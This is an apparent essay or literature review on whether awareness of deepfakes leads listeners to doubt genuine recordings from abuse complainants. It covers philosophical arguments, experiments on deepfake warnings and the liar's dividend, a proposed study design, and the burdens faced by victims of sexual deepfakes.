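Diamantis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about courts. In their example, a bystander filming her dog's trick happens to record a car crash, and her video shows that the plaintiff had a green light. She testifies that she used her phone's default settings and hands over the phone for inspection. Software could have generated the scene, but a stranger would have little reason to fake it and then lie under oath about someone else's accident. Diamantis and colleagues think the mere possibility of a fake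 gives a court no reason to exclude her video.

Unlike the bystander, who has no stake in the crash, Tomas has an obvious stake in his complaint. Diamantis and colleagues add that if courts excluded recordings for fear of fakes, they should exclude only those from witnesses with a plausible motive to lie. An opponent could claim that many complainants have such a motive. But a motive does not show how often people act on it. Truthful complainants want to be believed as much as lying ones do, so that wish alone cannot distinguish them.

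Some philosophers would still insist that the mere possibility of a fake matters. Diamantis and colleagues explain one view of knowledge, on which you know something only if you could not easily have come to believe it falsely. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery will almost certainly lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw, because she could easily have won. Perhaps, then, viewers cannot know things from video once anyone could easily have made a convincing fake, even if hardly anyone does. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that Duncan Pritchard, who holds a view of this kind, could reply that sophisticated fakes are improbable, but that this would undermine his own account, which deals with lotteries by asking how easily something could have happened, not how probable it was. In *Real Fakes*, Keith Raymond Harris makes the related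 argument that fakes can interfere with knowledge even among people who go on believing the truth.

These are serious problems for a theory of knowledge, but they need not matter much to the firm's owner. He has to decide whether to investigate the foreman or keep him away from apprentices, and a high probability is a good enough reason to do either.

### Why listeners might doubt too much

A listener who gives a recording less weight because fakes have become more common is reasoning well, but he makes a mistake if he overestimates how common they are among people like the complainant. Suppose 2 percent of false reporters produce a recording, but a doubting listener thinks 20 percent do. He ends up 46 percent confident that the report is true when he should be 90 percent confident, and this 44-point gap is a credibility deficit. Psychologists and others have suggested several reasons people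 might make this error.

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people usually believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true. This serves them well because most of what people say is honest. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an apparent motive to lie, an inconsistent story or a warning from a third party. Someone who has heard a lot about deepfakes has already had such a warning, and an accusation may suggest a motive to lie. The theory therefore makes it plausible that a general warning would lead people to view a genuine recording more suspiciously. It does not specify how strong the effect is or how long it lasts, and Levine developed it to explain how people judge one another's statements, not their videos.

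In *GenAI Mirage*, Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023) propose a more specific explanation, impostor bias, which is a tendency to doubt photographs, video and audio because one knows that AI can generate realistic ones. The name comes from impostor syndrome. They call it a bias because the doubt comes before any examination of the recording and does not depend on its quality or context. They expect it to become more common as synthetic media improve, and they worry particularly about its effect on investigators and courts.

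Casu and colleagues themselves describe impostor bias as "a hypothetical bias with no empirical basis yet". It would also be hard to identify in a single listener. A man who says "I don't trust videos any more" may have the bias, or he may be speaking loosely and have a fair idea of how many fakes he sees. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare his doubts about genuine recordings with how often recordings of that kind turn out to be fake.

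People may also doubt recordings they would prefer not to believe. Rini predicts that when a politician calls an embarrassing video a deepfake, supporters will accept the denial and opponents will hate the politician more for making it. The same can happen in private life. If the clip is genuine, the owner of Tomas's firm may have to dismiss a skilled foreman and explain himself to the boy's parents, while a fake would spare him this. Without lying to anyone, even himself, he can hold this video to a higher standard than one he liked. One test is whether he would ask the same questions if the clip showed Tomas hitting the foreman.

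What people hope or expect to find can also change what they think they see. Casu and colleagues describe a murder case in which an expert examined surveillance footage to find out whether a car had carried a passenger. He reported a face in a few frames. They think the face was a reflection, and that knowing what to look for may have misled him. When they showed such frames to 15 students without explanation, only two of the 165 answers identified a face with any certainty. The test was small and had nothing to do with AI, but a friend of the foreman might make a similar mistake when searching Tomas's clip for an odd shadow or a sixth finger.

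### Reasons for optimism

People have long known about doctored photographs and still believe one another, a difficulty for Rini's argument that she raises herself. Stalin's retouchers removed his fallen comrades from a group photograph until he stood alone, and in 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two Yorkshire girls had made with cardboard cut-outs. Rini replies that video grips people more than still pictures do, that software can produce fakes in bulk, and that until now people could check a doubtful photograph against a video.

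Her remaining reply is the most relevant to complainants. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm and pulling her away from the candidate. The campaign said that no camera had caught it, but other reporters then found two videos from different angles. The videos were persuasive because nobody believed that anyone could forge them overnight to fit a new accusation. If software can do that, finding a second recording does less to settle doubts about the first.

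Habgood-Coote thinks Rini is mistaken about what viewers were trusting. He argues that they always relied on shared rules about how people take, edit and publish pictures, as well as on the camera. He follows the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says we still trust news photographs, despite easy digital editing, because photographers regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. On this view, deepfakes weaken a practice that was already imperfect, and talk of an "epistemic apocalypse" is overblown.

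The history he describes supports him up to a point. After the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Newspaper photographers later won the public's trust by committing to the facts and using "faker" as an insult for those who did not. Colour film also recorded people unequally, because until the 1980s manufacturers set it up to reproduce white skin, and it often hid darker faces in shadow.

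Part of Habgood-Coote's case is out of date. He wrote that convincing deepfakes took skill, computing power and large collections of images, and he pointed to clumsy fakes of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents from 2022. People now make better ones with a cheap subscription. His argument about professional rules does not depend on deepfakes being hard to make, but Diamantis and colleagues object that most people in a legal dispute are not professional photographers and have strong reasons to break such rules when they are unlikely to be caught. Tomas does not belong to a profession that vouches for his videos either.

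Diamantis and colleagues call both Habgood-Coote's position and another of Harris's arguments "deepfake optimism." Harris argues that a video's value as evidence comes partly from its source, so viewers can keep trusting footage from a reliable broadcaster and be wary of the rest. This is sensible advice for people watching the news, but it offers little to Nadia, because she is the source of her own recording and the officer's distrust of her was the original problem.

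In *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga respond to Fallis's account of how signals carry information and say that their results also apply to pessimists such as Rini. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes the claims of both Fallis and Rini and doubts that deepfakes are especially good at making political falsehoods believable. The worked example suggests a fair objection that an optimist could raise against Fallis. He is right that more fakes lower the likelihood ratio, but a ratio of 20 is still strong evidence, and his theory alone does not determine whether the real ratio is closer to 20 or to 2.

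Diamantis and colleagues reject the optimists' arguments but end up fairly hopeful. They assume the worst case, which they call deepest fakes: fakes that cost nothing to make and that nobody can tell from genuine recordings by examining the content. Even then, they argue, courts would face a familiar problem, because people have always been able to lie and most of us detect lies only slightly better than chance. Medieval courts sometimes left the question to God by making the accused carry a hot iron and inspecting the burns three days later. Later courts refused to hear the witnesses they thought most likely to lie, including the parties to the case, until legislatures began to repeal those rules in the 1840s. Today's courts let nearly everyone testify and expect jurors to weigh each account against the rest of the evidence.

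Diamantis and colleagues expect jurors to come to treat a clip somewhat like a statement, checking it against other witnesses, other recordings and the circumstances in which it was made. They expect testimony to support recordings, whereas Rini feared that testimony would collapse without recordings to support it. Diamantis and colleagues also think that if the public comes to distrust video, jurors should bring that distrust into the jury room, along with their common sense and experience of life.

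Complainants have reason to be wary of treating a recording as worth only as much as the testimony behind it. Judges once thought it common sense that a woman who had been raped would complain at the first opportunity, and some officers still assume that a woman who had been drinking is probably lying. Such beliefs can then affect how people judge the recording as well. Diamantis and colleagues write that jurors "will simply require more before believing". They mean this as reassurance, but it also describes an everyday burden of proof moving onto the person with the recording. Tomas may be able to meet it with his doctor's note and his workmate. A woman whose partner hits her when nobody else is home may have only the recording and her word.

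## Do experiments find that people doubt genuine recordings more?

Some do, but the results are mixed, and none of the experiments seems to have involved a person reporting abuse. In one small experiment, a reminder that deepfakes exist made viewers less sure that a man who confessed in a genuine video was guilty. In much larger experiments, politicians usually gained nothing by calling genuine videos fake. Other researchers have found that viewers accept most genuine clips, and that many still rely on a video after being warned that it is fake.

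Research on this question is recent. According to Swansea University's *Trust in user generated evidence TRUE project launches*, no study as of 2022 had tested the common fear that deepfakes would make people distrust footage filmed by ordinary users. Much of the data dates from 2021 to 2024, when convincing fakes were harder to make than they are now.

### Reminders that fakes exist

The experiment closest to Tomas's case is in Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They filmed an actor playing John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe, in what appeared to be a secret recording. They made a deepfake version by swapping the actor's face for another man's. In April 2023 they showed American participants one version or the other, preceded by no warning, a general warning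 ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos") or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. A control group watched the genuine video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group's average was −0.29. The table gives the other groups' averages and the share of each group that thought him guilty and cited the video as a reason.

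| Warning | Genuine video: guilt rating | Genuine video: guilty because of video | Deepfake: guilt rating | Deepfake: guilty because of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 90% | 2.14 | 87% |
| General | 1.49 | 82% | 0.73 | 63% |
| Specific | 1.29 | 66% | 0.62 | 47% |

Without a warning, the genuine confession raised the guilt rating by about 2.5 points over the control group. The general warning reduced that increase by 0.7 points, a little over a quarter, but not by convincing viewers that the video was fake. Those who read the warning were slightly less likely to call the genuine video a deepfake than those who read nothing, though that difference could easily be chance. Clark and Lewandowsky connect the lower guilt ratings with what earlier researchers called "generalized uncertainty". If they are right, the owner of Tomas's firm could honestly say that he doesn't think the clip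 is fake and still give it less weight, and Tomas would struggle to counter that by proving the clip genuine.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each of the two groups had only 39 people. The estimated effect was 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary around the average), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.14, which is hardly noticeable, to 1.05, which is very large. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is about 0.45 or more, so small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Even if the result holds, 82 percent of the viewers who were warned still thought Carter guilty because of the video.

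The general warning also helped the man in the deepfake, who is in roughly Leila's position. It lowered his guilt rating by 1.4 points, twice the drop for the man who had really confessed. That would be a good tradeoff if the difference held up, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Viewers who had read the warning also still leaned towards believing the fake confession.

Earlier studies of warnings were less encouraging. Clark and Lewandowsky cite Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, who found that educational warnings about deepfakes did not stop people from being deceived but did make them distrust videos, including real ones. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from several studies that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all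 content. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

*Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes a Swansea study that tried to reduce overconfidence by telling participants how well they had distinguished real videos from fake ones. The feedback did not improve their accuracy, but it made them more suspicious of later videos than a control group was. Jenkins and her colleagues give no figures for the increase, so it may have been small.

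A well-known experiment by Andrew Lewis and colleagues shows that people are poor at detecting deepfakes, but it is weaker evidence that they distrust genuine footage. The researchers told participants that one of five videos had been altered. CESS, the Oxford research centre where Lewis worked, reports that 78 percent still could not pick it out. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* adds that participants more often mistook a genuine video for the deepfake than identified the deepfake. But four of the five videos were genuine, so a person choosing at random would wrongly pick a genuine one 80 percent of the time. Among participants who picked only one video, 39 percent were right, against 20 percent for random guessing.

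### When someone calls a genuine video fake

Tomas's owner knows that fakes exist, and he also hears the foreman say that this clip is one. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the largest test of such a claim's effect. It reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. The experiments used real incidents in which four politicians, none still in office, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a video of the remark, and others read a text made from the transcript.

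Participants then read either no reply or one that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. One kind of reply appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can know what is true these days. Another blamed the politician's opponents. Both called the story false or the video a deepfake. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

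When the story appeared as text, both replies increased support for the politician. Pooled across experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read only the story opposed supporting the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a reply calling it fake.

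Video was much harder to deny. Two of the experiments, in which about 3,500 people in total saw video, each tested both replies, and three of the four tests found no gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations just after an election, which may have made people more partisan. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 to 8 percent since the first experiment. The foreman's claim that any teenager could make the clip with an app is closest to the appeal to uncertainty, which failed against video both times.

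The text results may be more relevant to Nadia, whose report comes without a picture. In the last experiment, 44 percent of people who read about an incident and saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent of those who saw the politician blame opponents. Earlier experiments, with a vaguer question, had found no significant change in belief. Schiff and colleagues also compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, and the difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. People accused of abuse could always deny it, so for a complainant without a recording, "it's AI" may add little to what she already faced.

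When a politician in these experiments answered a written story by blaming opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of his own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. The gain among the other party weakens one reason to expect a smaller liar's dividend in private life, which is that a foreman has no loyal supporters who want to believe him.

A later experiment found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake does help a politician. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel recruited participants through German-language social media and a survey platform in early 2024 and analysed answers from 182 of them, mostly students. Each watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words and was asked to imagine finding it online with the claim that the speaker was drunk. They then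 read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.4 or 4.1 out of 7, depending on the politician, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology.

They were also more inclined to think that the genuine video had been manipulated. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), the deepfake claim raised the average from 4.1 to 5.2 for one politician and from 3.3 to 4.1 for the other. The false claim did not fully convince participants, but it moved them from being undecided, or doubting that the footage was fake, towards thinking it was. Even after an apology that confirmed the footage was genuine, the average for one video was almost exactly "undecided". General trust in the media did not differ between the two groups.

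The apology makes the experiment hard to interpret. A politician who apologises has admitted being drunk at work, so the gap in leadership ratings combines the benefit of lying with the damage from confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that viewers' belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. The experiment had no group that read no reply, so it can't show whether lying would have worked better than not replying, which is the comparison Schiff and colleagues mostly made.

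The two teams' findings may not conflict. Respondents found half of the videos in the American experiments at least somewhat familiar, and Grohmann and colleagues chose American footage for a German audience partly to avoid that. Someone who already knows a clip from the news has more reason to resist a claim that it is fake. Tomas's case is closer to the German experiment in that nobody has seen his clip before, but closer to the American ones in that the foreman's most realistic alternative to lying may be to say nothing.

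A false claim that a real video is fake can also come from someone who seems to have no stake. Clark and Lewandowsky in effect tested this when they showed viewers their specific warning before the genuine confession. The warning lowered the guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, and here viewers did become more likely to call the video a deepfake. They repeated this in 2024 with 223 British participants and a new video, in which an actor played a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. This time the false warning had a smaller effect (from 2.00 to 1.56) that could have been chance, and it hardly changed what viewers thought of the video's authenticity.

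### Rough footage and unfamiliar faces

Tomas's clip comes from a phone propped on a shelf, and it may be dark, crooked or blurred. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a video's appearance affects belief in its content. In three experiments in 2023, each with 333 to 365 Americans, participants watched an actor explain facts about viruses. Some saw the original, while others saw versions with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over it, an echo, or sound that lagged the actor's lips by a second. In the last experiment, AI had replaced the actor's face, voice or both.

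The visual distortions and the flaws in the AI-made versions lowered participants' ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the message was. The script was the same, and what participants learned from it hardly changed. Wegmann and colleagues had reasoned that people find information less credible when it is harder to take in, and that viewers use oddities in a picture to judge quickly whether to trust it.

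This could hurt victims who film on phones, even if nobody mentions AI. A viewer may feel that something is off about a dark clip without realizing that the lighting is the reason. But the experiment used a polished educational video, in which a ghostly double image is out of place. People expect phone footage of a fight to be shaky, and they might be more suspicious of a clip that looked too good. Participants in these experiments also weren't judging recordings as evidence against anyone. The study gives a reason to test ordinary phone footage, but it doesn't establish that people distrust it.

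People may judge phone video reasonably well. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) had 200 people and 95 AI detectors judge two sets of videos, one of which showed everyday activities the researchers had recorded on mobile phones. The people beat the detectors on both sets, and by more on the phone videos. But overall accuracy does not measure how many genuine clips people wrongly rejected, which is what matters to Tomas.

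In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants watched real and fake videos of celebrities while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Neither these signals nor the participants' answers reliably separated real from fake. Participants wrongly rejected 28 percent of the genuine clips of less familiar people, but only 10 percent of those of well-known people. They were also worse at spotting fakes of the well-known people, so familiarity seems to have made them more willing to accept a video, whether or not it was real.

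This evidence suggests that a police officer, who has usually never met the complainant or the person she accuses, may be readier to suspect her clip than a colleague who knows both faces. The owner of Tomas's firm knows the foreman's face, voice and workshop, which should help Tomas. But the participants were asked to sort real videos from fake ones, and people who aren't looking for fakes probably reject fewer genuine clips. Even while looking for fakes, the participants accepted more than 70 percent of the genuine clips of less familiar people.

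### Evidence against automatic disbelief

In several studies, people judge genuine videos more accurately than deepfakes, which would be unlikely if knowing about deepfakes made them reject whatever they saw. In Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people aged 21 to 40 judged real and deepfake videos and were more accurate on the real ones. Lancaster University's *Literature Reviews* summarises an older experiment in which participants tended to guess that videos were authentic, though the researchers had told them that half were fake. Truth-default theory would predict this tendency. High accuracy on real videos may therefore come more from a habit of answering "real" than from skill.

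Spearing and colleagues tested something closer to an accusation. They used AI to make a video of a woman on a local podcast saying that she had seen a politician, Christian Whittaker, drive away from a crash that badly hurt another woman. All the people and events were fictional. Participants read a briefing about the crash. Most then watched the video, some after a warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,250 British participants each time.

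The warning lowered belief in Whittaker's guilt, but participants who had read it still thought him more likely to be guilty than a control group did after reading only the briefing. Spearing and colleagues suggest that this belief persisted because participants who rejected the video had no other explanation for who had hit the woman. A fake can therefore go on harming people like Leila after an authority has labelled it. The result also counts against the idea that merely mentioning AI destroys an accusation.

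In the second run, a voiceover at the start of the video introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt more than the deepfake warning did, and even the two together removed only about half of the video's effect. Participants seem to have cared more about the accuser's character than about whether she had actually made the accusation. This is odd, because a doctor's reputation should not make a fabricated accusation more believable.

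The warning reduced belief in the doctor more than in the socialite, whereas in the worked example with odds the distrusted complainant lost most. The difference is probably due to the video's content. The podcast contained only the woman's account, not a recording of the event, and once the introduction had discredited her, there was less belief for the warning to reduce. The result therefore doesn't test the worked example or show that distrusted complainants are safe from the effect.

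The one sign of doubt spreading was that participants who had read the warning also rated the voiceover as less reliable, although the warning concerned the podcast clip. But the voiceover was part of the same video, so it is understandable that they lumped the two together. Doubt about a clip might also spread to a doctor's note or a workmate's account, but that would be a much larger step, which this experiment did not test.

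Jurors in a mock trial worried less about deepfakes than about who had filmed the evidence. The trial was part of Swansea University's TRUE project, which studies evidence that ordinary people record on their own devices. Sir Howard Morrison, a former judge of the International Criminal Court, presided, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*. The prosecution's case depended on a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. According to the university's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust*, the video came from Twitter, had been verified by the investigative group Bellingcat, and purportedly showed a second strike landing as rescuers tried to free an injured person from rubble. The defence argued that a jury could not rely on footage from an unidentified person whom nobody could call to testify.

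Jenkins and colleagues showed mock jurors a recording of the trial and analysed the language of their deliberations. The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses. They talked mostly about whether the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and fear of manipulation was not central. Some hesitated to rely on the video because the person who had filmed it could not testify.

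Tomas can testify, so the jurors' main difficulty would not arise in his case. But he probably would not have an expert to vouch for his clip, and the jurors trusted the Yemen video because of expert testimony. Jurors tend to discuss what lawyers raise, and the defence chose to attack the unknown source, so the jurors might have talked more about deepfakes if the defence had. The exercise, held in September 2023, used one video and had no comparison group. It is good evidence that jurors can discuss a contested video without getting stuck on AI, but it can't show how an open accusation of fakery would have affected them.

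In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 people short videos of speakers telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some videos were unaltered, some had smoothed skin and a virtual background, and some replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. Participants trusted the speakers in the altered videos less and felt less confident in their own judgments, especially when they saw altered and unaltered videos side by side. But they were no more likely to say that a speaker was lying, and no worse at telling truth from lies.

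A woman who joins a hearing by video from a refuge and uses a virtual background to hide where she is might lose some of the judge's trust, even if the judge does not think she is lying. The choice of question also affects the result. A researcher who asked only "Is she lying?" and not "Do you trust her?" would have found no harm. An officer who trusts a complainant a little less may well ask her for more evidence, even if he would not call her a liar.

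### Does suspicion of AI fall more heavily on some people?

There is little direct evidence that doubts about AI fall hardest on people whom listeners already doubt, though the history of disbelief in rape complaints gives reason to expect it. The most relevant study concerns writing, not video, and involved no accusations. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed participants profiles of invented freelance writers, each with a sample press release. People had written all the press releases, but half had been edited to sound more like a chatbot. The researchers varied the names and photographs and asked participants whether each writer had used AI.

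| Writer appeared to be | Share of ratings that said AI wrote it | Did the groups differ reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| A man / a woman | 42.2% / 35.3% | Yes, mainly when the text sounded like AI |
| White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% | No |
| East Asian / White American | 42.0% / 35.1% | Not once the analysis allowed for writing style |

Participants suspected men of using AI more than they suspected women. Kadoma and colleagues had predicted this because people associate technology with men. They had also expected participants to suspect East Asian writers more, on the assumption that those writers needed help with English, but the evidence for this was mixed. Participants who were sure that a person had written the sample rated their likelihood of hiring the writer at about 75 out of 100, while those who strongly suspected AI rated it at about 40. This penalty did not differ reliably by gender,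 race or nationality.

So suspicion of AI may depend partly on stereotypes about who uses it, which may differ from stereotypes about who lies. The foreman says that any teenager could make the clip, and the owner may find this easy to picture because Tomas is a teenager. He might find it harder to picture a woman of seventy faking a video of her carer. This is a guess from a study of press releases, and abuse cases could be very different because the listener may already hold strong views about the complainant.

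Spearing and colleagues gave one version of their AI witness a British accent and another an Indian accent. They expected British participants to believe the Indian-accented version less, in line with earlier work on real speakers, in which listeners judged eyewitnesses with standard accents to be more truthful. Instead, participants thought the Indian-accented video was less likely to be a deepfake and gave Whittaker higher guilt ratings after watching it. The researchers suggest that British listeners noticed more flaws in an artificial voice when it used a familiar accent.

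The explanation fits another finding they cite, that people are better at detecting deepfakes of people who resemble them demographically. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) describes a study of this kind, in which participants watched two ten-second clips and guessed the gender, age and race of the person in each. If listeners judge unfamiliar kinds of people less accurately, a jury unlike the complainant could make more mistakes about her recording, though not necessarily against her. Unfamiliarity led people to accept a fake in the accent experiment but to reject genuine clips in the celebrity study.

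### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have reminded people that recordings can be faked and then measured how far they believe someone who reports abuse. According to UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice*, the TRUE project will do related work on how laypeople and legal professionals judge the trustworthiness of user-recorded evidence, including how susceptible they are to doubts about deepfakes. But the project is about footage of atrocities, where the person who filmed is often unknown and is seldom accusing a colleague or partner.

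The missing experiment would start with a realistic case, which researchers who study rape trials already know how to create. Willmott and Woodhams (2026), in *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?*, filmed a re-creation of a genuine rape allegation and showed it to 156 people, who sat as 13 juries of 12. Actors could similarly re-create a case of assault in which investigators had established what happened. Participants would see the complainant's statement, the accused's denial and, in some groups, a short clip of the re-created assault, which the researchers had filmed on an ordinary phone.

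The design would need to vary at least three things:

- **The reminder.** Half the participants would first read a news story about deepfakes, presented as part of an unrelated task so that they did not guess the purpose. The other half would read a story of the same length about something else.
- **The complainant.** Half would meet a complainant who reported at once and was sober. The other half would meet one who had been drinking and waited two weeks, details that lead some officers to doubt a report without making it false.
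- **The recording.** Some would see the phone clip, and others would have only the complainant's account. A further group would see an AI-made clip of an assault that never happened, so that the researchers could tell whether the reminder made people more discerning or just more sceptical.

Participants would rate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely it was that the assault had happened. Researchers could compare the ratings of people who did and did not see the clip, express the weight they gave it as a likelihood ratio, and check whether the reminder lowered that ratio. Participants should also list what else they would want before acting, such as the original file, a medical record or a witness. A longer list after the reminder would directly measure a shift in the burden of proof.

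The researchers could distinguish reasonable doubt from a credibility deficit by telling some participants how often investigators had found forged recordings in similar cases, then checking whether belief fell further than that figure justified. Older research on disbelief suggests the deficit would be larger for the complainant who had been drinking.

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each group. Testing whether the reminder harms one complainant more than the other requires comparing two differences across four groups, and detecting a gap of *d* between those differences takes about 31.4/*d*² people in each group.

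| Size of effect (standard deviations) | People per group to detect the reminder's effect | People per group to detect a gap of that size between complainants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |

If the gap between complainants were 0.2, about the size of the liar's dividend for written stories, the four groups would need more than 3,100 people in total. That is feasible online, and Schiff and colleagues recruited nearly five times as many. It is much harder with deliberating juries, because jurors influence one another and researchers have to treat each jury as roughly one observation. *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) drew on a study of 863 mock jurors in 64 juries. Split into two groups of 32, those juries would reliably reveal only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations. Researchers could sensibly run the large experiment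 online and then test only its most important comparison with juries.

By November 2022 only 8 percent of one American sample had not heard of deepfakes, so even in a large experiment, nearly everyone in the group without a reminder would already know about them. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of being reminded, which is probably smaller than the effect of living for years among convincing fakes. To estimate the larger effect, researchers would have to show the same genuine clips to new participants every year and see whether belief falls. Schiff and colleagues did this on a small scale when they exactly repeated their 2021 experiment 21 months later. A politician's false claim about a video helped the politician a little in the repeat, after not helping at all the first time.

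## What do victims of AI-made sexual images have to prove when they report?

Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself may have to show that the image exists, that it is fake, and who made it. She needs people to disbelieve an image, whereas most of the experiments tested whether people still believe a genuine video. When researchers interviewed victims, proving that the image was fake stood out as a burden. In the cases that journalists have followed closely, though, schools and police more often got stuck because they could not find the image or identify who made it.

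In *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of 64 studies from psychology and the social sciences, Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025) report that hardly any of the studies explored what victims go through, and that little is known about how victims respond or whether they report. They found the studies by searching six databases in mid-2024.

### Proving that an image is fake

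Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) examine this burden closely in *There is nothing fake about the harm*. In June 2024 they interviewed 25 Australian adults over Zoom, for 48 minutes on average. Fifteen were victims (11 women and four men, aged 18 to 49), and ten had made or shared a sexual deepfake of someone else, or threatened to.

Like people whose genuine intimate pictures have been leaked, the victims were anxious and ashamed, feared for their jobs and did not know who had seen the images. But they also felt they had to prove that the images were not real, which Flynn and colleagues identify as one of the main harms specific to deepfakes. Stella (all the names are pseudonyms) did not want to explain herself "to a male police officer" and could not see how the police could have confirmed that the woman in the pictures wasn't her. Zara thought it would come down to "your word against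 theirs".

The man who sent Stella the images took advantage of this. He told her that the woman in them was her and that nobody else would know whether it was. He relied on people trusting pictures, unlike Tomas's foreman, who relies on people doubting them.

Stella seems to have been describing a conversation she dreaded, not one she had been through, and the paper quotes no victim whose report was rejected because an officer thought a fake image was real. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what victims expect from the police than of what the police do. That expectation can still do harm, because a woman who thinks she will have to defend herself may never report, or may leave out the pictures. Dotson calls this testimonial smothering.

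Somebody put deepfakes of Taylor on a fake page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content, and one of her managers followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". He had evidently believed the page was real, and he had some power over her job. Taylor's situation was the same as Leila's, although her manager seems to have been less bothered than Leila's head.

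Fifteen interviews can show that this burden exists and what it feels like, but not how common it is. The participants volunteered from a research panel, so people with the worst experiences may not have taken part. Flynn and colleagues did not interview victims of genuine leaks for comparison, so their claim that the burden is distinctive rests on earlier studies of those victims. Some cases may not have involved AI, because the screening questions covered any manipulated sexual image.

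The ten perpetrators' accounts suggest that making these images takes little effort and not much of a motive. Luca said he searched on Google, clicked on one of the tools it listed and put the picture in. Malik was surprised at how easy it was. John and his friends didn't care about the woman's side because they assumed she would never find out. These accounts are relevant to Nadia's report because an officer might wonder why her former boyfriend would go to so much trouble.

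### Why a fake is hard to disprove

Unlike Tomas, who can look for traces of the beating, Leila can look only for traces of the forgery, and most of those are on her former colleague's phone.

Leila's best hope is to find the photograph he started from. If a clothed holiday picture shows the same expression, the same strands of hair and the same light on her face, the head is unlikely to believe the fake is real, because someone would have had to photograph her twice in the same instant, once dressed and once not. But she has to recognise which photograph he used, and it may be one a friend took that she has never seen. If the app generated a new pose and expression, there may be no matching photograph.

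The body in the image is little help to Leila. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, by Eaton, Scott and colleagues, describes an experiment for which a graphic designer made nude images of three invented women, using the same computer-generated body and changing only the skin tone and face. Test viewers rated these images, and three of men made in the same way, between 3.0 and 3.7 out of 5 on average for realism. If one body can look moderately realistic under three different faces, a plausible body under Leila's face is very weak evidence that it is hers. Even a scar or a birthmark might not settle the question, because a sceptic could say the picture had been retouched.

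A victim who convinces one person that an image is fake may have to convince others later. Leila can persuade the head today, but the image may reach a parent next year without her explanation. Ashanti, one of the Australian victims, worried about a background check for a job and about an employer finding the picture 20 years from now. Even people who hear the explanation may not fully accept it. Many of Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers still relied on a fake confession after a specific warning, though people could respond differently to sexual images.

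### Belief, blame and harm

Someone who accepts that an image is fake may still blame the person in it or think it did her little harm. Surveys of public attitudes mostly measure these judgements, which readers can easily mistake for evidence of whether people believe an image is fake.

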